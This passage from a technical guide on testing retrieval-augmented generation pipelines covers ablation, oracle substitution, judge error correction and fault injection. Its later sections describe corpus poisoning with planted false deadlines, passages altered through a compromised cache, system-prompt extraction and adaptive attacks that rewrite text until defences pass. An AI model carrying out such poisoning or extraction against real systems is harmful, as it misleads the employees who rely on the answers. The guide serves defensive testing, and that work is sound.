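Removing a stage is the least work, but the results are the easiest to misinterpret. Without a reranker, the expenses assistant might pass all ten retrieved chunks to the generator instead of five. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that longer lists of passages contained the needed evidence more often, but that answers were best with a moderate number. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the longer input rather than the missing reranker. A fairer test would give the generator the retriever's top five chunks.

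Removing a graph also changes the format of the input, because the generator receives raw wiki text instead of summaries. A tester can reduce this problem by switching off only the step that merges entities from different chunks. *Less is More* (2025) argues that graph retrieval without this step works like ordinary retrieval, so any advantage of the graph must come from the connections that merging creates. This conclusion follows only if the two pipelines are otherwise identical. A tester can also keep the format by replacing a stage with another version, as *Who's the MVP?* (2025) does with the parts of an agent.

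Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, controlled for length more directly. Du edited the input of questions that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, had answered incorrectly. Adding the missing evidence lengthened the input by about 57 tokens, and deleting unhelpful passages shortened it by about 451. To separate the effect of content from that of length, Du also ran versions with irrelevant text of matching length in the same positions. Compared with those versions, adding the evidence corrected an extra 22.3% of the failures, and deleting the unhelpful passages corrected an extra 10.1%.

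Substituting a correct output is called oracle substitution. In the receipts example, the tester would replace one of the retrieved chunks in the generator's input with the correct policy page. If the answer changes to 60 days, the original input was at least partly responsible. If it stays wrong, retrieval alone can't explain the error. The result for a whole set of questions is a best case, since no real retriever always finds the right page.

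Replaying saved outputs means running the later stages several times on the same input. If the generator answers 60 days in six runs and 90 in four, the retriever can't be causing the variation. If it answers 16 every time because its input contains 16, the tester has to check the earlier stages. Replay also lets the tester compare two generators on identical passages, but it can't show how an agent would have changed its next search after reading better evidence.

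### Separating context from memory

Running the generator without documents shows what a model can answer from memory, but a correct answer with documents could still come from either memory or the documents. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also check the documents, calling the retrieved text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

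This gives a simple way to sort the results:

| Retrieved text | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The pipeline worked, or the model already knew | Probably the generator's fault |
| Insufficient | Memory, inference or a lucky guess | An earlier stage failed, and the generator should have declined |

Joren and colleagues found that 55.4% of the questions they took from MuSiQue came with insufficient text to answer them. Across their datasets, leading models from 2024 still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text. A developer who blocked every answer to these questions would therefore lose many correct ones.

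The check can also attribute an error to the wrong stage after corpus poisoning, because text can be sufficient but false. If the generator receives only a planted page with a 10-day deadline and repeats that deadline, the table attributes the error to the generator. If it also receives the genuine page, the two pages contradict each other, so the text counts as insufficient and the table attributes the error to an earlier stage. In both cases the false statement came from the collection, so the tester also has to check the source documents.

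A test without documents can also underestimate how much a model can answer from memory. Joren and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions without documents, but only 18.6% with them. The model may have been able to answer some of those questions from memory, but declined because the prompt contained no evidence. Requiring an answer to every question would probably give a better estimate, though it would also produce more lucky guesses.

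*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) maps how information from the question and the passages contributes to an answer inside the model. Correct answers drew on the evidence through deeper, more distributed routes, while wrong ones depended on shallow routes dominated by the retrieved text. Strong reliance on the passages is therefore not necessarily a good sign, even when they contain the right evidence.

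### Why stages must also be repaired together

Repairing one stage at a time can miss much of the possible improvement. Here are four invented accuracy figures for a GraphRAG pipeline, where a repair means substituting a stage's correct output:

```
as built                60%
retrieval repaired      70%
graph repaired          65%
both repaired           90%
```

The two repairs gain 10 and 5 points when made separately, but 30 when made together. The extra 15 points come from questions that need both repairs. For example, if the graph contains the wrong deadline and the retriever also picks the wrong part of the graph, correcting only one of these errors leaves the answer wrong.

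Testing every combination of repaired and unrepaired stages is called a factorial ablation. It shows how the stages interact, but doesn't settle how to divide the shared gain between them. One solution is to calculate what each repair adds in every possible order and take the average:

| Order of repairs | Gain from retrieval | Gain from the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 70 − 60 = 10 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
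| Graph first | 90 − 65 = 25 | 65 − 60 = 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists four conditions and says that only this method satisfies all four of them: the shares add up to the total gain, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and a member's share in a combination of games is the sum of its shares in each game.

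The value divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of a particular repair. If the company can repair only retrieval, it should expect a gain of 10 points, not 17.5. The original four figures are therefore more useful than the averages for deciding what to repair.

Testing every combination of n stages takes 2ⁿ tests, so five stages require 32. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 for an agent with five optional components, using a model with 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, tool use had a Shapley value of +17.7 points and planning had one of −2.9, so adding planning made results slightly worse on average. On 100 school mathematics problems, the agent solved 24% with all five components and 43% with the best three. With so few problems, the exact figures are uncertain.

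Du's experiment included a smaller factorial ablation on real failures. In 600 of the failures, the input lacked some of the evidence and also contained unhelpful passages. Adding the evidence corrected 197 of them, and deleting the unhelpful passages corrected 53. It follows from the published categories that both edits together corrected 285, of which 89 needed both. Another 27 became correct with a single edit but not with both. In a separate test with repeated runs on 180 questions, the average interaction between the edits wasn't clearly different from zero.

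These results also depend on the generator. When Du repeated the edits with four small models, any two models had exactly the same pattern of successful edits on only 54% to 69% of the failures that lacked evidence. A company that replaces its generator would therefore have to repeat the test.

### How often model judges are wrong

Checking thousands of claims by hand is impractical, so most of these methods use a language model as a judge. The judge's error rate depends on the model and the task. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), judges agreed with people on 82.4% to 95.0% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Two human annotators in that study agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

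In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences when judging whether a source document supported them. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) disagreed on up to 28.6%. The judge that Joren and colleagues used to label context as sufficient was right on 93% of 115 cases, with a margin of error of about five points.

Judges also err in different directions. *The RAT* (2026) found that judges of both retrieval and answers accepted too many failures, so the pipeline seemed more successful than it was. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested legal questions, the judge was too strict, accepting 62.1% of answers while people accepted 72.0%.

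A judge can get the average nearly right and still make many mistakes on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores for a university policy assistant with human scores, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores for whether the retrieved text supported the answer were almost the same (1.67 and 1.63), but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.40. For correctness, kappa was 0.14.

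Claim tracing is especially sensitive to such mistakes because it relies on several judgements in a row. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, all five checks in the receipts example would be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). One wrong check can make the hallucination appear to enter at the wrong stage.

When the aim is an overall rate instead of a single diagnosis, a tester can correct for the judge's known errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these error rates in its estimates. The simplest form of such a correction is:

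```
true rate = (reported rate − F) ÷ (T − F)

T = share of correct answers that the judge accepts
F = share of wrong answers that the judge accepts
```

For the legal judge, T was 85% and F was 3.2%. If the judge accepted 50% of answers in another test, the corrected estimate would be (0.50 − 0.032) ÷ (0.85 − 0.032), or about 57%. The correction assumes the judge's error rates stay the same on the new questions, and it doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong.

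A hand-labelled sample is therefore necessary even with a good judge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 cases to improve the judge's instructions and another 108 to check the finished version. Keeping the two sets separate matters because a judge will usually look better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

### Applying the tests to a graph pipeline

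A graph pipeline needs an additional check because a model has already rewritten the documents before anyone asks a question. Misra et al. (2026) point out in *KGCQual* that most quality checks examine the finished graph and assume the extracted facts are reliable, although most errors arise during extraction. These facts are usually stored as triples of two entities and the relation between them.

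Extracting triples from text can drop important qualifications. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, which extraction may turn into a triple stating that he did. The triple is correctly formatted and connects real entities, so only a comparison with the source would reveal the error.

To measure such errors, a tester can draw a random sample of chunks and have two people list the triples in each without seeing the model's output. Suppose they agree on 400 triples, the model extracts 380, and 342 of those match. Then 90% of the extracted triples are correct (342 ÷ 380), and the model has found 85.5% of the agreed triples (342 ÷ 400). A test needs both measures because omitting a deadline can cause a false answer as easily as getting it wrong.

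*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports only the first kind of error. Of 6,014 extracted triples, 2.4% had a problem. The evidence gave no basis for 0.65% of the triples, and another 0.27% distorted its meaning or direction. Most of the other problem triples were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it. The check covered only extracted triples, so it couldn't count facts that the model had left out.

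The error rate alone doesn't show how much the errors affect the answers. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) deleted 40% of the less common triples from a graph, and accuracy changed only from 64.85% to 65.28%. Many of the deleted triples were probably irrelevant to the test questions. But one wrong deadline could spoil every answer about receipts.

The next step is therefore to answer the test questions from a corrected graph, which is an oracle substitution for graph construction:

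```
1. Correct the triples from every chunk the test questions depend on.
2. Correct any entities that the software merged or separated by mistake.
3. Rebuild the descriptions, communities and summaries.
4. Run retrieval and generation with the same settings as before.
5. Repeat with correct retrieval results, for both the old and new graph.
```

If the tester skips the third step, the generator may still receive the old error in a community summary. Rebuilding may also introduce new errors, so the tester should trace any remaining false claims. The fifth step supplies the figures for a factorial ablation like the invented one above. Without these figures, the tester might see a small improvement from correcting the graph and wrongly conclude that the graph hardly matters.

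A hallucination is much easier to trace if the graph records where each fact came from. *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Sarin, Singh and Mehta, 2026) describes a financial graph that stores the supporting evidence for every relation and keeps conflicting observations for review. The system builds the graph from overlapping groups of three pages, so a sentence that depends on the previous page is less likely to lose its context. The paper assesses the graph separately from the answers, so that errors in building it aren't confused with errors in retrieval or calculation.

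A hand-labelled sample measures ordinary extraction errors, but it is a poor way to find an attack. If an attacker has added one false relation to a graph of 6,000 relations, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including it. Even if the sample includes it, labelling may not expose it. If the planted page gives a 10-day deadline, the people labelling it will record 10 days, and the model's extraction will appear correct.

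## Robustness tests at each stage

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting the data that passes between two stages and measuring what changes downstream. It is the reverse of oracle substitution, which replaces a stage's output with a correct one. A tester who plants a single relation in a graph knows where it is, whereas a random sample of the graph would probably miss it. The tester needs a copy of the pipeline that real users don't see and a way to record and replace the data between its stages.

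In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) test individual stages without changing the pipeline's code. They place a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between the pipeline and the outside services it calls. The proxy works out which stage a call belongs to and changes the request or the response. Every later stage then runs normally on the corrupted data, so a retriever that receives a corrupted query searches with it. The proxy can't reach a stage that makes no suitable network call. For this kind of reason, they could not corrupt the retriever's output in three of their five pipelines.

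### A corruption for each boundary

Each row below gives a local measure of the corruption's effect on the next stage's output and an end-to-end measure of its effect on the answers.

| Boundary | Corruption | Local measure | End-to-end measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question → rewriter or retriever | Reword the question but keep its meaning | Share of the original top k passages still retrieved | Correct answers that become wrong |
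| Document → collection | Plant a document with a false claim | How often it reaches the top n and the top k | Attack success rate |
| Document → chunks | Shift every chunk boundary by half a chunk | How often the sentence with the answer stays whole and reaches the top k | Correct answers that become wrong |
| Retriever → reranker, and reranker → generator | Swap the positions of two passages | How often the reranker selects different passages | Answers that change |
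| Chunk → entity extractor | Change how the text names an entity | Share of extracted relations that change or disappear | Wrong answers to all questions about that entity |
| Graph → graph retrieval | Delete a true relation or add a false one | How often the retrieved material loses the true relation or includes the false one | Wrong answers, or attack success rate |
| Internal prompt → model | Reword an instruction, or remove it | Outputs that change or break the required format | Correct answers that become wrong |
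| Internal prompt → any output | Add a unique marker string | Stage outputs and stored items that contain the marker | Answers, links and files that contain it |

Tests should vary the number of planted documents, because the effect isn't proportional to the number. *TriShieldRAG* predicted that its defence would hold until half of the retrieved passages were planted, but the measured limits on three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. When five passages are retrieved, a single planted one makes up 20% of them, which is close to the lowest of those limits.

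If an attack changes both the question and the collection, the tester should also run each change separately. The code for *PIDP-Attack* has modes for this, including the altered question without retrieval, the altered question with a clean collection, and planted passages with a normal question. Without these separate runs, the tester might blame the collection for an effect that comes entirely from the question.

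Testing with shifted chunk boundaries involves no attacker. If the assistant finds the 60-day deadline only when a cut falls just before "They must be submitted", an ordinary edit higher up the page could stop it from finding the deadline. Nie and colleagues varied the size and style of chunks, but shifting the boundaries while keeping the size fixed isolates the effect of where the cuts fall. Position swaps take even less work. Yin and colleagues used them and found that a late position can help an attacker against the reranker but hinder the same attacker against the generator.

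Editing entity names tests the extractor. Wen and colleagues found that changing a few words could distort a graph. Deleting or adding relations in the graph itself skips extraction, so it tests only what happens once the graph is wrong. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) varies how much of the graph is deleted and how much the attacker can see, from only the ranking of results to the graph itself. Random deletions mostly hit relations that no test question uses, so testers should also delete the ones the questions depend on. Tests that add a false relation need a control, such as adding an equally well-connected true relation, because any addition changes the node degrees that GraphRAG uses for ranking.

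A stage that filters documents needs two measures of its own: the share of retrieved planted documents it removes and the share of clean ones it removes by mistake. The second is needed because a filter that discarded everything would score perfectly on the first. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports both, alongside attack success and accuracy.

### Reworded prompts and marker strings

In mutation testing, software developers check their tests by introducing small faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. The same method works for internal prompts. For example, the expenses assistant has an instruction to refer unanswered questions to Finance. Rewording that instruction should leave the answers essentially the same, while deleting it should lead to more invented answers when the wiki doesn't cover a question.

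A company that relies on a fixed test set to detect unauthorised prompt changes can check the set by deliberately changing the prompt, for example by deleting an instruction. If the deletion doesn't change the results, either the model behaves as the instruction requires even without it, or the test set has no question to which the instruction applies. If a tester makes 20 changes that ought to matter and the test questions detect 14, the other six indicate which questions to add.

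To test for leakage, the tester puts a different random marker string, or canary, into each internal prompt and searches for these strings in every answer, log and stored item. If the marker from the extractor's prompt appears in an entity description, that prompt has leaked into the graph.

A marker in the output proves that the system prompt leaked, but a prompt can also leak without its marker. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, collected 11,000 requests that reliably made their document assistant reveal its system prompt, and used them to test Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools with a marker check. Neither tool's check was effective at detecting the leaks. A model asked for its instructions may well leave out a meaningless string placed before them, and the check then misses the leak. Several markers inside the instructions, such as an invented form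 number in the middle of a sentence, should be harder to leave out, though the check would still miss a paraphrase that drops them.

A poorly worded request can miss a marker that is present, so a tester who tries only one request may underestimate the leakage. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses markers to audit methods meant to keep the examples in a prompt private, and for this reason it has a language model rewrite the probing request.

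### Passages altered after retrieval

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, September 2026) gives a detailed example of fault injection at the boundary between retrieval and generation. It assumes an attacker who can rewrite passages there, for instance through a compromised cache, but can't change the models, the index or the choice of passages.

The pipeline retrieved three passages per question from a collection of short factual statements, to which Fasolino had added ten fuller passages. Simple rules replaced a name in the passages with another of the same type, changed a number, or inserted a negation. The only generator was a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, instructed to answer only from the passages. The study covered 1,911 answers to 37 distinct questions.

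| Passages actually altered | Runs | Correct answers lost | Answers that repeat an altered value | Answers that decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

"Correct answers lost" counts only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passages. Many of those losses were refusals, not false answers. The third column matters to an attacker who wants the assistant to stop working, while the fourth, where the rate never exceeds 23.5%, matters more to one who wants employees to believe in a 10-day deadline. The last two columns overlap because the model also declined to answer in 57.6% of the responses that repeated an altered value.

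The rows are based on alterations that Fasolino confirmed. This check was necessary because attempts to alter all three passages succeeded in only 6% of cases with the number rule, as most passages contained no suitable number, and in 37% with the negation rule. An earlier version of the study ranked the rules by strength without this check, and Fasolino withdrew the ranking. The new results don't support ranking the rules by correct answers lost either. However, the model repeated altered names and numbers far more often (15.2% for each) than inserted negations (1.1%), although the automatic check may have missed some of the negations.

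The first row is a weaker control than Fasolino suggests. Its 418 runs have no altered passages because the rule found nothing to change, so they tend to involve different passages and questions from the other rows. The model declined in 31.3% of them, but in only 12.2% of a separate set of runs with clean passages for every question. Some of the differences between rows may therefore come from the questions. A stricter design would alter zero, one, two and three passages for the same questions, using only passages that every rule can change.

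Other controls help explain why the model was so easy to mislead. It answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages and 77.6% with clean ones. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer all 147 times. It evidently could answer many of the questions unaided but followed the instruction to use only the passages, so it had nothing to check a false passage against. Results might be quite different with a prompt that allowed the model to use its own knowledge, or with questions about private documents.

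Holding retrieval fixed is appropriate for this attacker, because no other stage comes between the cache and the generator. But it leaves out the chunking, retrieval and reranking that can stop a planted document. The study used three passages throughout, so it doesn't show whether retrieving more would help.

### Reading the two measures together

Naveed and colleagues corrupted several boundaries of the same pipelines, using only questions that had previously run without a fault. Language models then judged whether the targeted stage had become faulty. The table leaves out one type of corruption that had a single run.

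| Corruption | Runs | Fault confirmed | Wrong answers among the confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell the main entity before embedding | 74 | 74 | 3 (4%) |
| Add a wrong year to the rewritten question | 43 | 43 | 7 (16%) |
| Cut the query in half before embedding | 76 | 76 | 16 (21%) |
| Replace the entity in the rewritten question | 16 | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| Surround the evidence with passages about similar entities | 150 | 33 | 17 (52%) |
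| Rank some or all of the evidence too low to reach the generator | 60 | 29 | 26 (90%) |
| Remove the evidence from the retriever's output | 60 | 50 | 49 (98%) |

The judges' rules count any misspelling or lost constraint as a fault, so the 100% confirmation rates in the first four rows are almost guaranteed by definition. Naveed and colleagues also chose the published runs from a larger set of 634, favoring confirmed faults. Injections produced a confirmed fault in 54% of the full set and 67% of the published selection, so pipelines absorb more faults than the table suggests.

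When a fault greatly changes one stage's output but not the final answers, a later stage may have repaired the damage, or the answers to the test questions may not have depended on the damaged stage. The logged output of the next stage helps distinguish these cases. If a misspelled query still retrieves the right passage, the retriever tolerated the misspelling. If the passage is missing but the answer is still correct, the generator probably relied on what it learned in training, so the fault would still matter for questions about private documents.

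A stage is worth protecting if a small change there causes many wrong answers. For example, moving a chunk from sixth to seventh place hardly alters the ranking, but if the generator receives only six chunks, the move can remove the only evidence. In this study, an operator with time for one extra check would do better to verify that the evidence reaches the generator than to correct spelling in queries.

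If neither measure changes, the corruption may be too weak. Before concluding that the pipeline is robust, the tester should strengthen the corruption until the local measure changes.

Tests with injected faults can also overstate how well a monitoring tool works. Naveed and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to find faulty stages from the logs. The agents' F1 scores were 0.80 and 0.82 on injected faults but 0.58 and 0.52 on natural ones. An injected fault such as a wrong year in a query is probably easier to spot than a natural one such as an answer that leaves out half of what an employee asked for.

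### Paired questions and clean rebuilds

A tester should run the same questions with and without the corruption and count the answers that change in each direction. An error in the first version of Fasolino's study shows why. A rounding formula always altered at least one passage, even in the runs that were supposed to be the clean baseline:

```
147 answers with the original passages:    115 correct (78%)
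147 answers in the supposed baseline:      102 correct (69%)

correct → wrong:   14
wrong → correct:    1
```

If the changes were random, about as many answers should improve as get worse, and a split as uneven as 14 to 1 would occur only about once in a thousand times (McNemar's test). Comparing 78% and 69% as two separate samples gives weaker evidence of a real difference (p is about 0.09). A reviewer noticed the uneven split, and the search for its cause uncovered the error.

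After fixing it, Fasolino ran identical inputs twice. The wording matched in only 88.4% of cases, but 115 answers were correct in one run and 114 in the other. Every test plan needs a repeat like this to show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

Tests of a defence need four runs per question: clean and attacked, each with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong used this design to test TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage. When they counted matching text, the defence seemed to have no effect, because it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others. When they read those 40 cases, they found that 16 of the removals were genuine but only 6 of the additions were.

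Repeated runs of the same question are not independent, so margins of error should come from resampling whole questions. Naveed and colleagues resample their test questions 2,000 times, keeping all runs of each question together, and recalculate the score each time.

The tester should also restore the clean collection and index after testing each planted document, because a document meant for one question may otherwise turn up in the results for the next. With an embedding index, this only requires removing a few entries. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) adds its planted passages to an unchanged index of up to 5.2 million passages, and uses the same index for the attacks it compares. A graph is harder to restore, because indexing may have merged the planted claim into existing descriptions. The tester can restore a saved copy of the clean graph or rebuild it. The tester should also clear caches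 and saved conversations.

### What no successes in 300 trials proves

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, its true success rate could still be about 1%. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which 300 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 0.01
```

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

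The trials have to be independent. Ten runs of each of 30 questions make 300 trials, but if each question always gives the same result, the tester has only 30 separate observations, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. The bound applies only to the attack and the kind of questions tested.

An attacker usually needs just one success. The chance of at least one in n independent attempts follows the same formula as the chance that test questions catch a changed prompt, 1 − (1 − p)^n:

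| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

A pipeline that passed 300 trials without a failure could still have a 1% failure rate, which would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of at least one success. The attempts may not be independent, however. If 1% of questions are always vulnerable and the rest never are, 100 attempts at one question are no better than a single attempt, while attempts at 100 different questions still give a 63% chance. A tester can check which case is closer by repeating some attacks on the same question and spreading others over many questions.

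### Why the attacks have to adapt

Testing against a fixed list of attacks overstates safety because developers can adjust a defence until it stops every attack listed, while an attacker can study the defence and change the text. *TriShieldRAG* measured this effect. Its three-layer defence screens documents on entry, reranks them by trust, and compares answers from three language models. Against PoisonedRAG's published texts on NQ, it reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

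An adaptive attacker then changed only the presentation of the planted documents, not their false claims. All 500 documents tested got past the entry screen, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without a defence. The other layers didn't compensate because they relied on the same poisoned passages. The three models' agreement score could reach 0.96 while almost every attack succeeded, so their agreement didn't show that the answer was correct.

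In an adaptive test, the tester gets a description of the defence and, if possible, its decision on each attempt. The tester revises the attack after every failure until a fixed budget runs out, then measures the finished attack's success rate on new questions. Success rates at several budgets are more informative than a single figure.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates for fixed and adaptive attacks separately. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks against its defence succeeded an average of 2.9% of the time with one small model and 1.8% with another. The most effective adaptive attack succeeded 7.5% and 5.0% of the time, respectively. With the first model, successful adaptive attacks took a median of 19 rounds, compared with 11 against an earlier defence. The median is only a rough guide to the attacker's effort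 because it excludes attacks that never succeeded and a round means something different for each attack.

Tests described as "adaptive" are not always hard. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the term to planted texts that GPT-4 paraphrased or people rewrote by hand. These rewrites are designed with the filter in mind, but they are much weaker than repeatedly revising a text in response to the filter's decisions. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), combining several defences reduced the success rate of the paper's own attack to 25.6% but increased the delay sixfold. Adaptive versions of the attack regained some of their effectiveness against a reranker.

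### Which benchmarks run end to end

Tran and colleagues list several benchmarks for RAG under attack or with conflicting evidence, including SafeRAG, which tests corpus poisoning, and KnowShiftQA, which tests conflicts between retrieved text and what the model learned in training. The benchmarks in their table measure retrieval and answers separately, so they can show whether a planted text failed before or after retrieval. None of the measures covers a query rewriter, a reranker or an internal prompt.

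For graph-based retrieval, *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) tests a version of GraphRAG on RGB, an older benchmark that controls what share of the supplied documents is irrelevant or inaccurate. This measures how well the system handles bad documents, but not whether it would retrieve an attacker's document from a large collection. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, both from before 2025.

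| Test | What it changes | Stages it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRAG | Planted text | Retrieval and generation |
| KnowShiftQA | Facts that conflict with the model's memory | Retrieval and generation |
| *Divide and Doubt* | Planted documents in full Wikipedia collections | Retrieval, added defences and generation |
| Naveed and colleagues' dataset | One fault at a chosen stage | All live stages of five pipelines, from question to answer |
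| RGB, as used with GraphRAG | Share of bad documents supplied | Processing of the supplied documents and generation |
| *GraphRAG-LTM* | Relations in the graph | Graph retrieval and generation |
| He's test on building regulations | Planted passages | Graph construction, retrieval and generation |
| Fasolino's study | Text of the retrieved passages | Generation only |

Naveed and colleagues' dataset covers the most stages, but its faults imitate ordinary errors rather than attacks. The test by He comes closest to a complete attack on a graph pipeline. He also notes that each published graph attack has its own test system and definition of success, so the reported rates are hard to compare. *SilentRetrieval* calls for shared benchmarks of attacks and defences, such as RSB. Until such a benchmark covers every stage, operators will learn more from running a few attacks on their own pipeline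 than from comparing published success rates.

### What an outside tester can do

A customer of a hosted product can't see the intermediate data but can still run most of the end-to-end measures. The customer can reword questions, repeat them, and plant harmless test pages in an area that the assistant searches but other employees don't rely on. Like any test of someone else's system, this requires permission.

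Harmless markers can partly replace the missing intermediate data. Suppose the test page gives a false 10-day deadline and mentions an invented form number, and the tester asks for the deadline and the relevant form. If the answer gives the correct deadline but includes the form number, the page reached the generator, which rejected the false claim. If neither the false deadline nor the form number appears, the tester can ask again using words from the page's title. If the form number now appears, the page is in the index. Probably either the original question failed to retrieve it or the reranker dropped it, but the tester can't tell which.

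Repeating the same unrelated control questions in every session helps detect changes by the supplier. If the answers to these questions shift on the same day as the test results, an update is a likely cause.

Finally, the tester can delete the page and keep asking about the form until the number disappears from the answers. The time this takes shows how long a false statement could remain after it is corrected, whether in an index, a graph or a saved conversation.
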